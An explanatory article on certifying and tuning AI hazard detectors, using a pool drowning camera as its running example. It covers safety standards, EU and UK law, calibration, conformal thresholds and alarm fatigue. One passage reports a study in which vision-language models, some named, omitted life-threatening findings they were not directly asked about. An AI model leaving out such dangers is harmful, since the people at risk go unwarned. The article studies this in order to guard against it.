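In a factory or a vehicle, a detector may replace equipment instead of people, and that equipment often has a certified reliability. Engineers who certify a safety function under IEC 61508 use two methods, neither of which works well for a model that has learned from examples. They use records of similar parts to estimate how often hardware will fail at random. They try to prevent design mistakes, which aren't random, by specifying what the system must do and checking the design against the specification.

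Nobody can write a complete specification of how a drowning swimmer will look on camera. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a set of training examples takes the place of the written specification, and this set will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Although an inspector can check that a valve closes at a given pressure, no equivalent check covers every way a child might lie on the pool steps behind other children.

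Failure rates are also a problem, because a model doesn't wear out. It will normally give the same answer for exactly the same images, so if it misses a swimmer once, it would miss them again. Its miss rate therefore depends on the scenes it is given, which differ from pool to pool. A second copy of the model would protect against a broken computer, but it would miss the same swimmer.

The scenes a detector sees also change. The National Academies call a mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives in use "distribution shift". Their examples include medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used at one with very different patients. They add that training tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, which is a particular worry for hazard detectors because hazards are rare. At a pool, a repainted floor or an inflatable slide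 might raise the miss rate even though no component has failed.

Car makers have one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics, and another, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. For example, a working camera and computer may fail to recognise a pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for the conditions that trigger such failures, then improve the system or restrict its use. This suits learned models better, but it doesn't produce a failure rate that an engineer can look up.

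The National Academies found that learned components have significant error rates and that their validity depends on assumptions nobody can check before deployment. The Academies also concluded that current components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because they discount rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

One proposal is for developers to divide the conditions of use into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and have a separate team collect the test data. The system should also detect when it is outside the conditions it was built for, although that check may rely on a learned model that also makes errors. Much of this still needs research, but a buyer can already ask the supplier for the miss rate in each scenario, such as a crowded shallow end or low evening sun, instead of a single average.

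ISO and IEC do not yet have a settled way to certify such models. Their joint technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technology into three groups: technology that engineers can assess with existing functional-safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are enough. A deep network that recognises people would not belong in the first group. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set them.

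### Letting a certified sensor hold the safety function

Industry commonly gives the safety function to something simpler. For example, a safety-rated laser scanner can protect workers from a robot arm that could crush them. It measures the distance to whatever is nearby and cuts power to the arm if anything enters a fixed zone. The scanner doesn't need to recognise a person, so its makers can specify and test its behaviour. An AI camera watches a wider area and slows the arm when somebody seems to be heading towards it. If the camera misses the worker, the scanner still stops the arm. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes this position in its title, and its published summary emphasises safety systems independent of the AI that steers a robot.

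The arrangement works only if the AI camera can trigger an earlier stop but can never cancel or delay the scanner's. Factories will be tempted to let the AI override the scanner, because a simple scanner also stops the robot for pallets and stray packaging. But if the AI can cancel a stop whenever it classifies an object as a pallet, a worker it misclassifies as a pallet has no protection left. The safety function then depends on the AI, whatever the designers call it in their documents.

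A simple sensor can do this job only when the danger has a simple physical sign, such as something being where nothing should be. A person's presence in a pool isn't a sign of danger, because swimmers are supposed to be there, and an interlock can't remove the water. The nearest equivalent is a wearable sensor that sounds an alarm after too long underwater. ukactive notes that glare and cloudy water don't affect such devices, but that they protect only swimmers who are wearing them, and a swimmer may remove or lose one.

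Vehicles fall in between. A lorry reversing at walking pace can stop within a short distance, so a simple proximity sensor may be able to trigger the brakes in time. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, even if the brakes act instantly. It can't brake for everything nearby, so its system must recognise whether an object beside the road is a lamp post or a pedestrian about to step out. The AI therefore has to perform part of the safety function.

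Where no certified sensor can provide independent protection, designers have to provide it another way. A warehouse can put a barrier between forklifts and walkways, and a vehicle maker can restrict automated driving to lower speeds or certain weather. The manager of the example pool can admit fewer swimmers, close the deep end when staff are short, or keep the lifeguard.

### What the law requires before installation

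Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and an outside body must assess the product. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The Act also lists some high-risk uses, including safety components in the management of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supplies.

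Suppliers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it and state its accuracy. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These rules alone would not stop a manager from cutting staff, and being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

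The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for safety components of products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The deal was also meant to handle AI requirements for machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation, so that machinery makers would not face overlapping rules. Suppliers should check the Act's current text before relying on either change.

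The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform safety functions, and machinery that contains such systems. It is debatable whether this includes a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to leave the safety function to a conventional sensor.

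Road vehicles have their own approval rules, and most of the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to them directly. A stand-alone pool detector probably falls outside the high-risk category, because a pool isn't machinery and lifeguarding isn't among the listed uses. If so, an EU pool operator's duties come mainly from national law on pools and workplaces.

In British factories, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 restrict what a detector may replace. They require employers to keep people away from dangerous machine parts, or to stop those parts before anyone reaches them. Employers must use fixed guards as far as practicable, then other guards or protective devices, and only then rely on training and supervision. A camera that only sounds a warning would not normally justify removing a guard.

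When the driver of a construction vehicle can't see behind it, a US federal rule requires the employer either to fit a reversing alarm that people can hear above the surrounding noise or to have an observer signal that it is safe to reverse. As the rule is worded, an AI camera that warns only the driver meets neither requirement, so a contractor who installs one still needs the alarm or the observer.

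A British pool manager has no comparable rule. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require a suitable risk assessment, and a review of it when there is reason to think it is no longer valid or when circumstances change significantly. Installing a detector could be such a change, and removing a lifeguard certainly would be. The manager should complete the review before changing the rota, using staged hazards at that pool with the proposed number of staff on duty.

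## Calibrating the detector's confidence scores

Staged hazards also show what a detector's scores mean at a particular pool. A score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance that somebody is in danger, and a manager who assumes it does may set the alarm threshold too high or too low.

A neural network produces a number of any size, called a logit, which a standard formula converts into a score between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't make the score accurate. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which is large when the right answer gets a low score. Even after the network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, pushing its scores closer to 0 or 1 still reduces the penalty. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that this left the accurate image classifiers of the time overconfident. One network's error rate on new images fell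 from 29% to 27% during part of its training, while its probabilities got worse.

Object detectors have the same problem, according to *Beyond Classification* (2023). Two detectors that are equally accurate on medium-sized objects can differ in how well their confidence scores match how often they are right. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two public detectors on the same 4,306 images. With the threshold at 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. An operator who switched detectors and kept the old threshold could double the miss rate without knowing it.

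### Measuring and correcting the scores

To measure calibration, a tester runs the detector on labelled clips, groups the clips by score and calculates the fraction of each group that shows a real hazard. A reliability diagram plots this fraction against the group's average score, so the points for a well-calibrated detector lie close to the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the fraction and the score, weighted by the number of clips in each group.

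Suppose a tester collects 1,000 clips, half of them staged hazards. For simplicity, the detector gives each clip one of three scores. The numbers are invented.

| Raw score | Clips | Real hazards | Observed frequency | Gap | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 100 | 25% | 15 points | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 300 | 75% | 15 points | 0.75 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 15, or 12 percentage points. The detector is overconfident at both ends, but the low end matters more for safety. A score of 0.1 should mean that one clip in ten shows a hazard, but the true figure is one in four.

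Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by the same number, T, which the developer fits on labelled examples kept out of training. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. With T = 2, the logit becomes 1.1 and the score becomes 0.75, which matches the observed frequency. Real data never fit this neatly, but the method often works well. Guo and colleagues found that most networks had an ECE of 4 to 10%, and in one of the worst cases temperature scaling reduced it from 16.5% to 1.3%.

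Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each raw score with how often detections with similar scores were correct, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues found this simple correction better than a method that builds calibration into a detector's training.

Neither correction makes the detector better at telling hazards from harmless scenes, because both keep the clips in the same order. Temperature scaling changes no alerts if the threshold is 0.5. But if the threshold is 0.2, the clips that scored 0.1 would now score 0.25 and trigger alerts, so anyone who recalibrates a detector has to reconsider its threshold too.

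The corrected scores also apply only to the mix of clips in the test. Half of those clips show a hazard, but in the first section's example only one stretch of video in a thousand did. If the clips are otherwise alike, the odds of a hazard in a clip with a corrected score of 0.75 fall from 3:1 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3%. A supplier who calibrated on staged clips and then displayed "75%" to a lifeguard would overstate the danger by a factor of about 250.

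### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

When hazards are rare, a detector can be almost perfectly calibrated and still useless. If it gave every stretch of video a score of 0.001, and one stretch in a thousand contained a hazard, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, even though its scores couldn't distinguish hazardous stretches from safe ones.

The same weakness can go unnoticed in a less extreme detector. Suppose that, out of 10,000 clips, 20 show a crowded shallow end and score 0.05, but 8 of those 20 contain a hazard. The gap between the score and the actual hazard rate is 35 percentage points, yet it adds only 0.07 points to the ECE. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any group instead of the average. That could expose the problem at the shallow end, although 20 clips give only a rough estimate. Testers should also check calibration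 separately for crowded water, small children and poor light, because a group defined by score can mix all of these with easy scenes.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) trained a model to estimate the probability that each box from a road-object detector contains a real object. On ordinary driving images, its average calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But in fog, 17% of the boxes it rated at about 9% contained real objects, so it understated the probability for those boxes by almost half.

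Calibration tests for detectors can also leave out misses. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) points out that a test counting only correct and false detections omits everything the detector treated as background. A swimmer the detector mistook for part of the pool floor would not appear in the results.

Such a swimmer may have no score to correct, because many detectors score only the boxes they propose and may propose none around the swimmer. The worst misses that Sandireddy illustrates, including a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze, all scored zero because the detector had proposed no box even at a confidence of 0.001. Taylor and colleagues' detector missed 11 to 18% of the objects in their images at every usable threshold. Detecting these objects requires a better model or a better view.

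### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

A manager who wants to limit misses can do so without turning scores into probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose a threshold from labelled examples so that the average error stays below a chosen limit. It works with any model and needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. For a hazard detector, the steps are:

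1. Choose α, the highest acceptable average miss rate.
2. Collect n labelled hazards that played no part in training. For each, record the highest score the detector gave while there was still time to act, or zero if it gave none.
3. For each possible threshold λ, calculate R̂(λ), the share of these hazards that scored below it.
4. Choose the strictest threshold, meaning the highest and therefore the one with the fewest alerts, for which n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

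Suppose the manager has 199 staged hazards and sets α at 5%. If m of them score below the threshold, R̂ is m/199 and the left-hand side simplifies to (m + 1)/200. This is 5% when m is 9 and 5.5% when m is 10, so the manager can allow at most 9 misses. The threshold is therefore the tenth-lowest score.

The extra 1/(n+1) in the formula conservatively counts the next hazard as a miss. If that hazard is of the same kind as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses the hazard only if that score is in the bottom ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

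According to the second section, the example pool needs a detector that misses no more than 14% of hazards if the lifeguard keeps watching. With α at 14%, the manager could allow 27 misses among the 199 hazards. Very strict targets need more data. To justify any threshold other than alerting all the time, the method needs at least 19 hazards for a 5% target and at least 99 for a 1% target. It also can't make up for hazards the detector never proposes. If ten or more of the 199 have a score of zero, no useful threshold meets the 5% target.

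### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). If a manager repeated the calibration many times with fresh sets of hazards, the detector would miss at most 5% of new hazards overall, but any one set could give a higher or lower miss rate. With 199 hazards and 9 allowed misses, there is a 46% chance that the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 5%, and about a 10% chance that it is above 7%. To be 95% sure of staying below 5%, the manager could allow only 4 misses. That stricter rule seems better for a pool, which will install one detector with one threshold.

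The guarantee also assumes that the calibration hazards and future hazards are alike, as if drawn at random from the same population. The example pool has one life-threatening submersion every five years, so collecting 199 real ones would take nearly 1,000 years. The manager therefore has to use staged hazards, and the guarantee then covers only staged hazards. If a dummy on the pool floor is easier to detect than a child among other children, the detector will miss more than 5% of real children. The manager also can't count 199 frames from five drills as 199 hazards, because frames from the same drill are almost identical.

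A detector can meet its overall target while performing poorly on some groups. When Sandireddy set thresholds for a 5% miss rate, both detectors met it overall but missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without flames. They met the overall target because they missed fewer of the images of fire, which were easier. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, since smoke is often the first sign of a fire. Similarly, a supplier who calibrates across ten pools might meet the target while missing a fifth of the hazards at the darkest one. Calibrating each site or group separately solves this, but each then needs its own set of labelled hazards.

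### What the guarantee costs in practice

The method limits misses and lets false alarms rise as far as necessary. With Sandireddy's 5% target for misses, the detectors raised alarms on 1.2 to 3.0% of harmless images. With a 1% target, they did so on 6.7 to 21.9%. The highest rates came from a rule that ignored very small boxes to reduce false alarms. Some of the hardest images contained only a distant fire or a thin plume, so once the rule discarded their small boxes, the threshold had to fall almost to zero.

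In medical imaging, the number of false positives depended on what counted as a hazard. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) applied the method to a model that finds small growths in lung scans, aiming to detect 90% of them. When a growth counted only if at least three of four radiologists had marked it, the model found 91% of growths with 2.25 false positives per scan. When one radiologist's mark was enough, finding about 91% produced 118 false positives per scan, too many to be useful. The manager of the example pool likewise has to decide, before collecting hazards, whether a tired swimmer clinging to a lane rope counts as one.

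Developers can reduce false positives by preparing the model for calibration during training. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports that this cut false positives by 23 to 42% on average in a model that outlines tumours, while keeping the miss rate under control.

A detector whose threshold was calibrated in one set of conditions can miss too many objects in another. In a driving study, Taylor and colleagues allowed a detector to miss 20% of road objects, a loose target for anything that protects people. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate night-time thresholds brought misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image. On another set of images, a single threshold for all weather led the detector to miss 25% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses within the 20% limit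 with no more than about six false boxes per image. The system would have to know the weather to use these thresholds, and the researchers tried to recognise fog from the camera image alone but failed. Mathematicians can add a term to the guarantee to allow for changed conditions, but in practice nobody knows how large it should be.

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extended the method to cover a detected object's position and type as well as whether the detector finds it. The lead author is affiliated with the French rail operator SNCF, but they tested the method on everyday photographs, not railway images. Taylor and colleagues repeated the threshold step and got nearly the same result, a miss rate of 2.0% against a target of 2%. They also describe an earlier study of railway signals, which fixed the threshold and enlarged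 the boxes until they covered the signals. Two of the three detectors could not meet the target, because enlarging boxes does not help when the detector has drawn none in an image.

All of these guarantees cover only the detector's output, and they don't determine how many false alarms are worth one avoided miss.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

Since the guarantee fails when conditions change, a system should warn staff when they have. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of runway detection for landing aircraft, sort the available monitors by what they check:

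- **Operating conditions:** whether the system is being used as its designers intended, for example in enough light.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** whether an image differs from the training data.
- **Model failure:** whether the model's internal activity or output suggests that it is making a mistake, as when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

At the pool, a light meter and a test of water clarity could cover much of the first check without any AI. An unfamiliar-input monitor might flag a new inflatable slide, but the absence of an alert doesn't establish that the detector is working. Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best, because a model may handle a strange image well and fail on an ordinary one. They also note that most of these monitors were designed for classifying whole images and that few exist for object detection.

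An experiment with a robot arm supports their caution. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, used cameras to predict where a person's joints would move, with conformal margins around each prediction so that the robot could stop in time. A filter rejected unfamiliar images and movements. It distinguished images of people from a set of tiger images almost perfectly, but it removed only 2 of the 436 cases in which a joint moved outside its predicted margin.

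Another drawback was that the researchers set the filter to reject roughly a tenth of familiar inputs. The robot could reuse its previous prediction when this happened, but a pool detector can't safely do the same, because a swimmer who was safe a few seconds ago may now be in danger. If the detector rejects an image, somebody has to watch that part of the pool.

In simulation, the margins kept the estimated rate of dangerous failures just below one per million hours. A machinery safety standard requires a rate below that limit, but it also requires protection against faults. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their system has a single channel with no backup hardware.

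### Comparing models and sensors

Another way to find doubtful cases is to run two detectors and look for disagreement. If each detector misses 20 of 100 submersions, and both miss the same 15, they disagree about 10. A system that alerts when either detector responds will catch those 10, but it will still miss the other 15, with no disagreement to flag them. The two detectors will probably share fewer misses if they use different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and sonar.

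Trains allow a stronger check, because signal positions are known in advance. In the system simulated in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), a train that fails to detect a signal at an expected position goes into a safe mode and stops, instead of treating the lack of a detection as safe. Where this check doesn't apply, a train can still miss a signal and overrun it. Nobody knows in advance where a swimmer will get into trouble, but a pool could use the same idea to check the camera's view. If the system can't find a fixed mark on the pool floor, something is blocking the view or the water is too cloudy.

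A hazard detection system also needs a rule for when its sources disagree. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) combines an object detector with vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in words. If only the detector reports a hazard, the system flags it at a confidence of 0.70 or more and discards it below 0.40. If the other models report a hazard, the system does not dismiss it just because the detector did not report it. This is a sensible way to limit misses, but the rules still need quantitative validation. Fixed cut-offs are also risky with raw scores, since Sandireddy's two detectors had very different miss rates at the same cut-off.

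### Hazards a model can report but leaves out

Vision-language models could watch for many dangers at once, but they may report only those they are asked about. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) compares this to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when told to report everything significant, in only 8 to 53% of cases when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, and never when told to report only the nodule. The effect was weaker in descriptions of driving hazards.

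This also happened with images. Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the four models to count pairs of ribs. Two never mentioned either object while counting, although they usually did when asked to describe everything they saw. The other two mentioned the star about half the time.

More capable models did not reliably do better. In another test with 24 descriptions, when asked only about nodules, GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every valid answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out in nearly all of its valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases. Shin ran these tests in June 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

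Following instructions is a fair defense where the models were forbidden to mention anything else, but a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid a warning about a collapsed lung. Either way, the omission leaves the patient in the same danger. Similarly, if a pool operator asks a model only whether anyone is lying still on the bottom, it could correctly answer "no" while a swimmer struggles at the surface. Calibrating that answer wouldn't help, because the model has given no score for the hazard it left out.

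Shin's remedy is a second model that checks the first model's report against the original description for critical omissions. In 24 cases it found every omission. This is encouraging, but 24 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 12%. The second model also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with no additional hazard. At that rate, 1,000 uneventful pool clips would produce about 125 false alerts.

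The evidence is also limited because language models judged most of the answers, the scan descriptions were artificial, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally strong in live video. A buyer can still easily repeat the basic comparison by giving the model the same clips twice, once with the narrow instruction it will use at the pool and once with a request to report every danger, then counting the hazards it reports only in response to the broader request.

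## Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal risk control fixes the miss rate without limiting the number of false alarms. A manager can instead assign a weight to each kind of error and look for the threshold at which the weighted errors balance.

### Weighing a false alarm against a death

Suppose a stretch of video has a calibrated probability p of showing a real hazard. If the detector alerts, there is a chance p that the alert is true and averts a loss, B, and a chance 1 − p that it is false and costs C. Alerting is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

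pB > (1 − p)C

Rearranging this gives the standard rule:

alert when p > C / (C + B)

If a false alarm did as much harm as a true alert prevented, the alarm threshold would be a hazard probability of 0.5. The threshold is far lower when a true alert would prevent a death.

At the example pool, staff reach 95% of flagged swimmers in time, but the lifeguard would have reached 60% in time without the alert. Half of those whom nobody reaches in time die, so each true alert prevents 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.175, deaths on average. If we assume that the manager values preventing a death at £2 million and the staff time lost to a false alarm at £5, B is £350,000. The threshold is then about 1 in 70,000, so the detector should sound even when it is more than 99.99% likely that nobody is in trouble.

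No tester could confirm that a detector is calibrated at such low probabilities. If each clip truly had a 1 in 70,000 chance of showing a hazard, a tester would need 700,000 clips to find about ten hazards. The manager can more easily apply the rule to the number of false alarms per true alarm, which they can count.

### Eleven thousand false alarms for each true one

Suppose the pool's detector gives five false alarms a day, or 8,750 over five years of 350 open days each. If the pool averages one life-threatening submersion in that time and the detector flags 80% of them, it gives an average of 0.8 true alarms, which is about 11,000 false alarms for each true one. Even a lifeguard who worked every shift for three years would have a better than 60% chance of never hearing a true alarm.

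A better detector would make little difference. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value. If the pool's detector gave only one false alarm a week, there would still be more than 300 false alarms for each true one.

Under the cost rule, five false alarms a day are well worth accepting. The pool spends about £55,000 of staff time for each true alert, and each true alert is worth £350,000. The detector would still pay for itself at 32 false alarms a day, so a manager who followed the rule might well lower the threshold.

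But the rule assumes that a false alarm has no further effect once the lifeguard goes back to work. If each false alarm makes the lifeguard slower to respond to the next alert, C is larger than £5 and grows with the number of false alarms. B also falls, because a true alert averts fewer deaths when fewer people act on it.

A small decline in staff response can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose the manager lowers the threshold and sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. If staff still deal with 95% of flagged swimmers in time, the joint miss rate falls from 12% to 8.5%. If the extra false alarms reduce that 95% to 80%, the joint miss rate rises to 22%. The break-even point is about 91%, so a fall of about four percentage points in response cancels a gain of ten in sensitivity. This is because the slower response affects every flagged swimmer, while the lower threshold helps only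 the extra one in ten, most of whom the lifeguard would have caught anyway.

### What false alarms do to the next response

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this "cry-wolf" effect in experiments described in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, looking at how false alarms changed people's fear and their efforts to protect themselves. Participants saw a series of three warnings that an electric shock was coming. In one version, they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning appeared. A lifeguard's alarm is about someone else's danger, so false alarms could affect lifeguards differently.

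In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the other 10% responded to all the alarms or none. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true, because a person who responds to a quarter of them at random will respond to only a quarter of the real emergencies. Reliability also affects speed. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

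A lifeguard at the pool who applied matching literally would answer one alarm in 11,000. None of these experiments tested a rate close to that, and a lifeguard can look at the water instead of guessing.

Being able to check an alarm makes a large difference to how people respond. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged 80% of faulty products and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing how common faults were.

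| Experiment | Participants, all conditions | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|
| No way to check an alarm | 56 | Ignored most alarms, acting on about 16% by the second half |
| Check took about 8 seconds | 80 | Checked almost every alarm |
| Check took about 14 seconds | 60 | Checked most alarms |
| Extra task added to the workload | 60 | Ignored most alarms |

In the first experiment, 35 people had alarms that were true half the time or less, and 16 of them ignored more than 90% of those alarms. This was sensible for most of them, since the scoring penalised a missed fault and a needless response equally. But when participants could check whether an alarm was true, they did so even though nine in ten were false, and they made the right decision on 98% of the alarms. However, they completed about a fifth less of their other task than people with similarly unreliable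 alarms and no way to check.

A lifeguard can check an alarm quickly if it shows where to look and the view is clear. But lifeguards also have to deal with rule-breaking and answer swimmers' questions, so they are busy, like the students in the fourth experiment. The manager may therefore do more to keep lifeguards responding to alarms by taking away other duties than by raising the threshold. Where people can't check alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every one, as airline pilots must for collision-avoidance alerts.

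*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies of people who worked with an automated aid while doing another task. For every 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the rate of obeying without checking rose by about 7 points and the rate of checking fell by about 5. The checking figure comes from only three publications, but it fits Manzey and colleagues' results. People who distrust an alarm often check before they act, which does little harm if checking takes a second or two.

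False alarms may also do less harm to trust when people understand what caused them. In a driving simulator, warnings with no visible cause reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while unnecessary warnings with an understandable cause did not. Similarly, an alarm set off by a child who has dived for a toy should reduce trust less than one set off by an empty patch of water.

### Whether false alarms are worse than misses

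*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and missed detections. In the experiment, 32 students did a joystick tracking task and reported when a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right in 60% of trials. One version of the 60% alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

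Students took an average of 0.8 seconds to report a failure with no alarm, 0.9 seconds with the alarm that missed failures and 1.9 seconds with the one that gave false alarms. Those with the false alarms were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm at all. Their tracking suffered even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, although this alarm never missed a failure. False alarms had therefore reduced students' reliance on the alarm's silence as well as their compliance with its warnings. Manzey and colleagues saw no clear sign of reduced reliance, so this effect may depend on the task.

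The experiment's design helped students cope with misses, though. Dixon and colleagues told them which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after every trial whether they had been right. Students whose alarm missed failures learned to watch the gauge, and they caught about 95% of the failures the alarm missed. Lifeguards don't get this kind of feedback, so the experiment is a poor reason to accept more misses at a pool, although it is a good reason to count the harm from false alarms.

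However, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a cockpit traffic alert improved pilots' accuracy when its threshold produced four false alarms for every miss, which suggests that designers can justify some extra false alarms.

Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. The 60% alarms fit this estimate, since students who had them did worse on average than those with no alarm. But where hazards are rare, even a detector that never sounds is usually right, so the manager should compare the joint miss rate with and without the detector instead of relying on overall accuracy.

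### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff hear many patient-monitor alarms that need no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 13% in intensive care and 1% on a general ward needed action. The researchers then estimated how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

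| Alarms from the same child needing no action, previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. False alarms may not be the whole cause, because the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. The nurses' phones also showed only a room number and the word "monitor", so they had to go to the room to find out whether a sensor had slipped or a child had stopped breathing. A larger study by the same group found that the mean response time was over 10 minutes and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*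 (2017).

Staff can keep responding quickly to one kind of alarm even when many others are sounding. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, for problems such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms, which had their own sound, in a median of 11 seconds, and this time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds and rose by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour.

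These results are more reassuring than Bonafide and colleagues', but Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false or how many each nurse had heard. A nurse could also confirm an alarm without treating the patient. In interviews, some staff described ignoring alarms when several sounded at once or when one patient's monitor kept sounding.

Tired staff may also turn alarms off. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence them. If staff silence a pool detector, it can't alert them to any hazard, whatever its threshold.

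It is unclear how easily managers can improve the response to alarms. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a 2025 study, examined a programme in two intensive care units. Excluding responses slower than 20 seconds, average response times rose from 1.8 seconds before the programme to 2.3 seconds afterwards in the children's unit, and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the adult unit. Response times were already so short that the programme had little room to improve them.

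### Cutting false alarms without raising the threshold

A designer can also add a second check to each alert. This removes some false alarms at any given threshold, but it may reject real hazards or use up time.

A second sensor can confirm the first sensor's detections. Suppose the pool adds sonar and sounds the alarm only when the camera and the sonar agree. If the sonar confirms 90% of the real hazards the camera flags and 10% of its false alarms, false alarms fall from five a day to one every two days, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. If staff still deal with 95% of flagged swimmers, the joint miss rate rises from 12% to about 15%. But if false alarms had already reduced the staff response to 80%, the joint miss rate would be 24% before the change, and adding the sonar would lower it to about 15% if the response returned to 95%. The manager therefore has to measure the response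 before deciding whether to add the sonar. Sounding the alarm when either sensor detects a hazard would catch more hazards but produce more false alarms.

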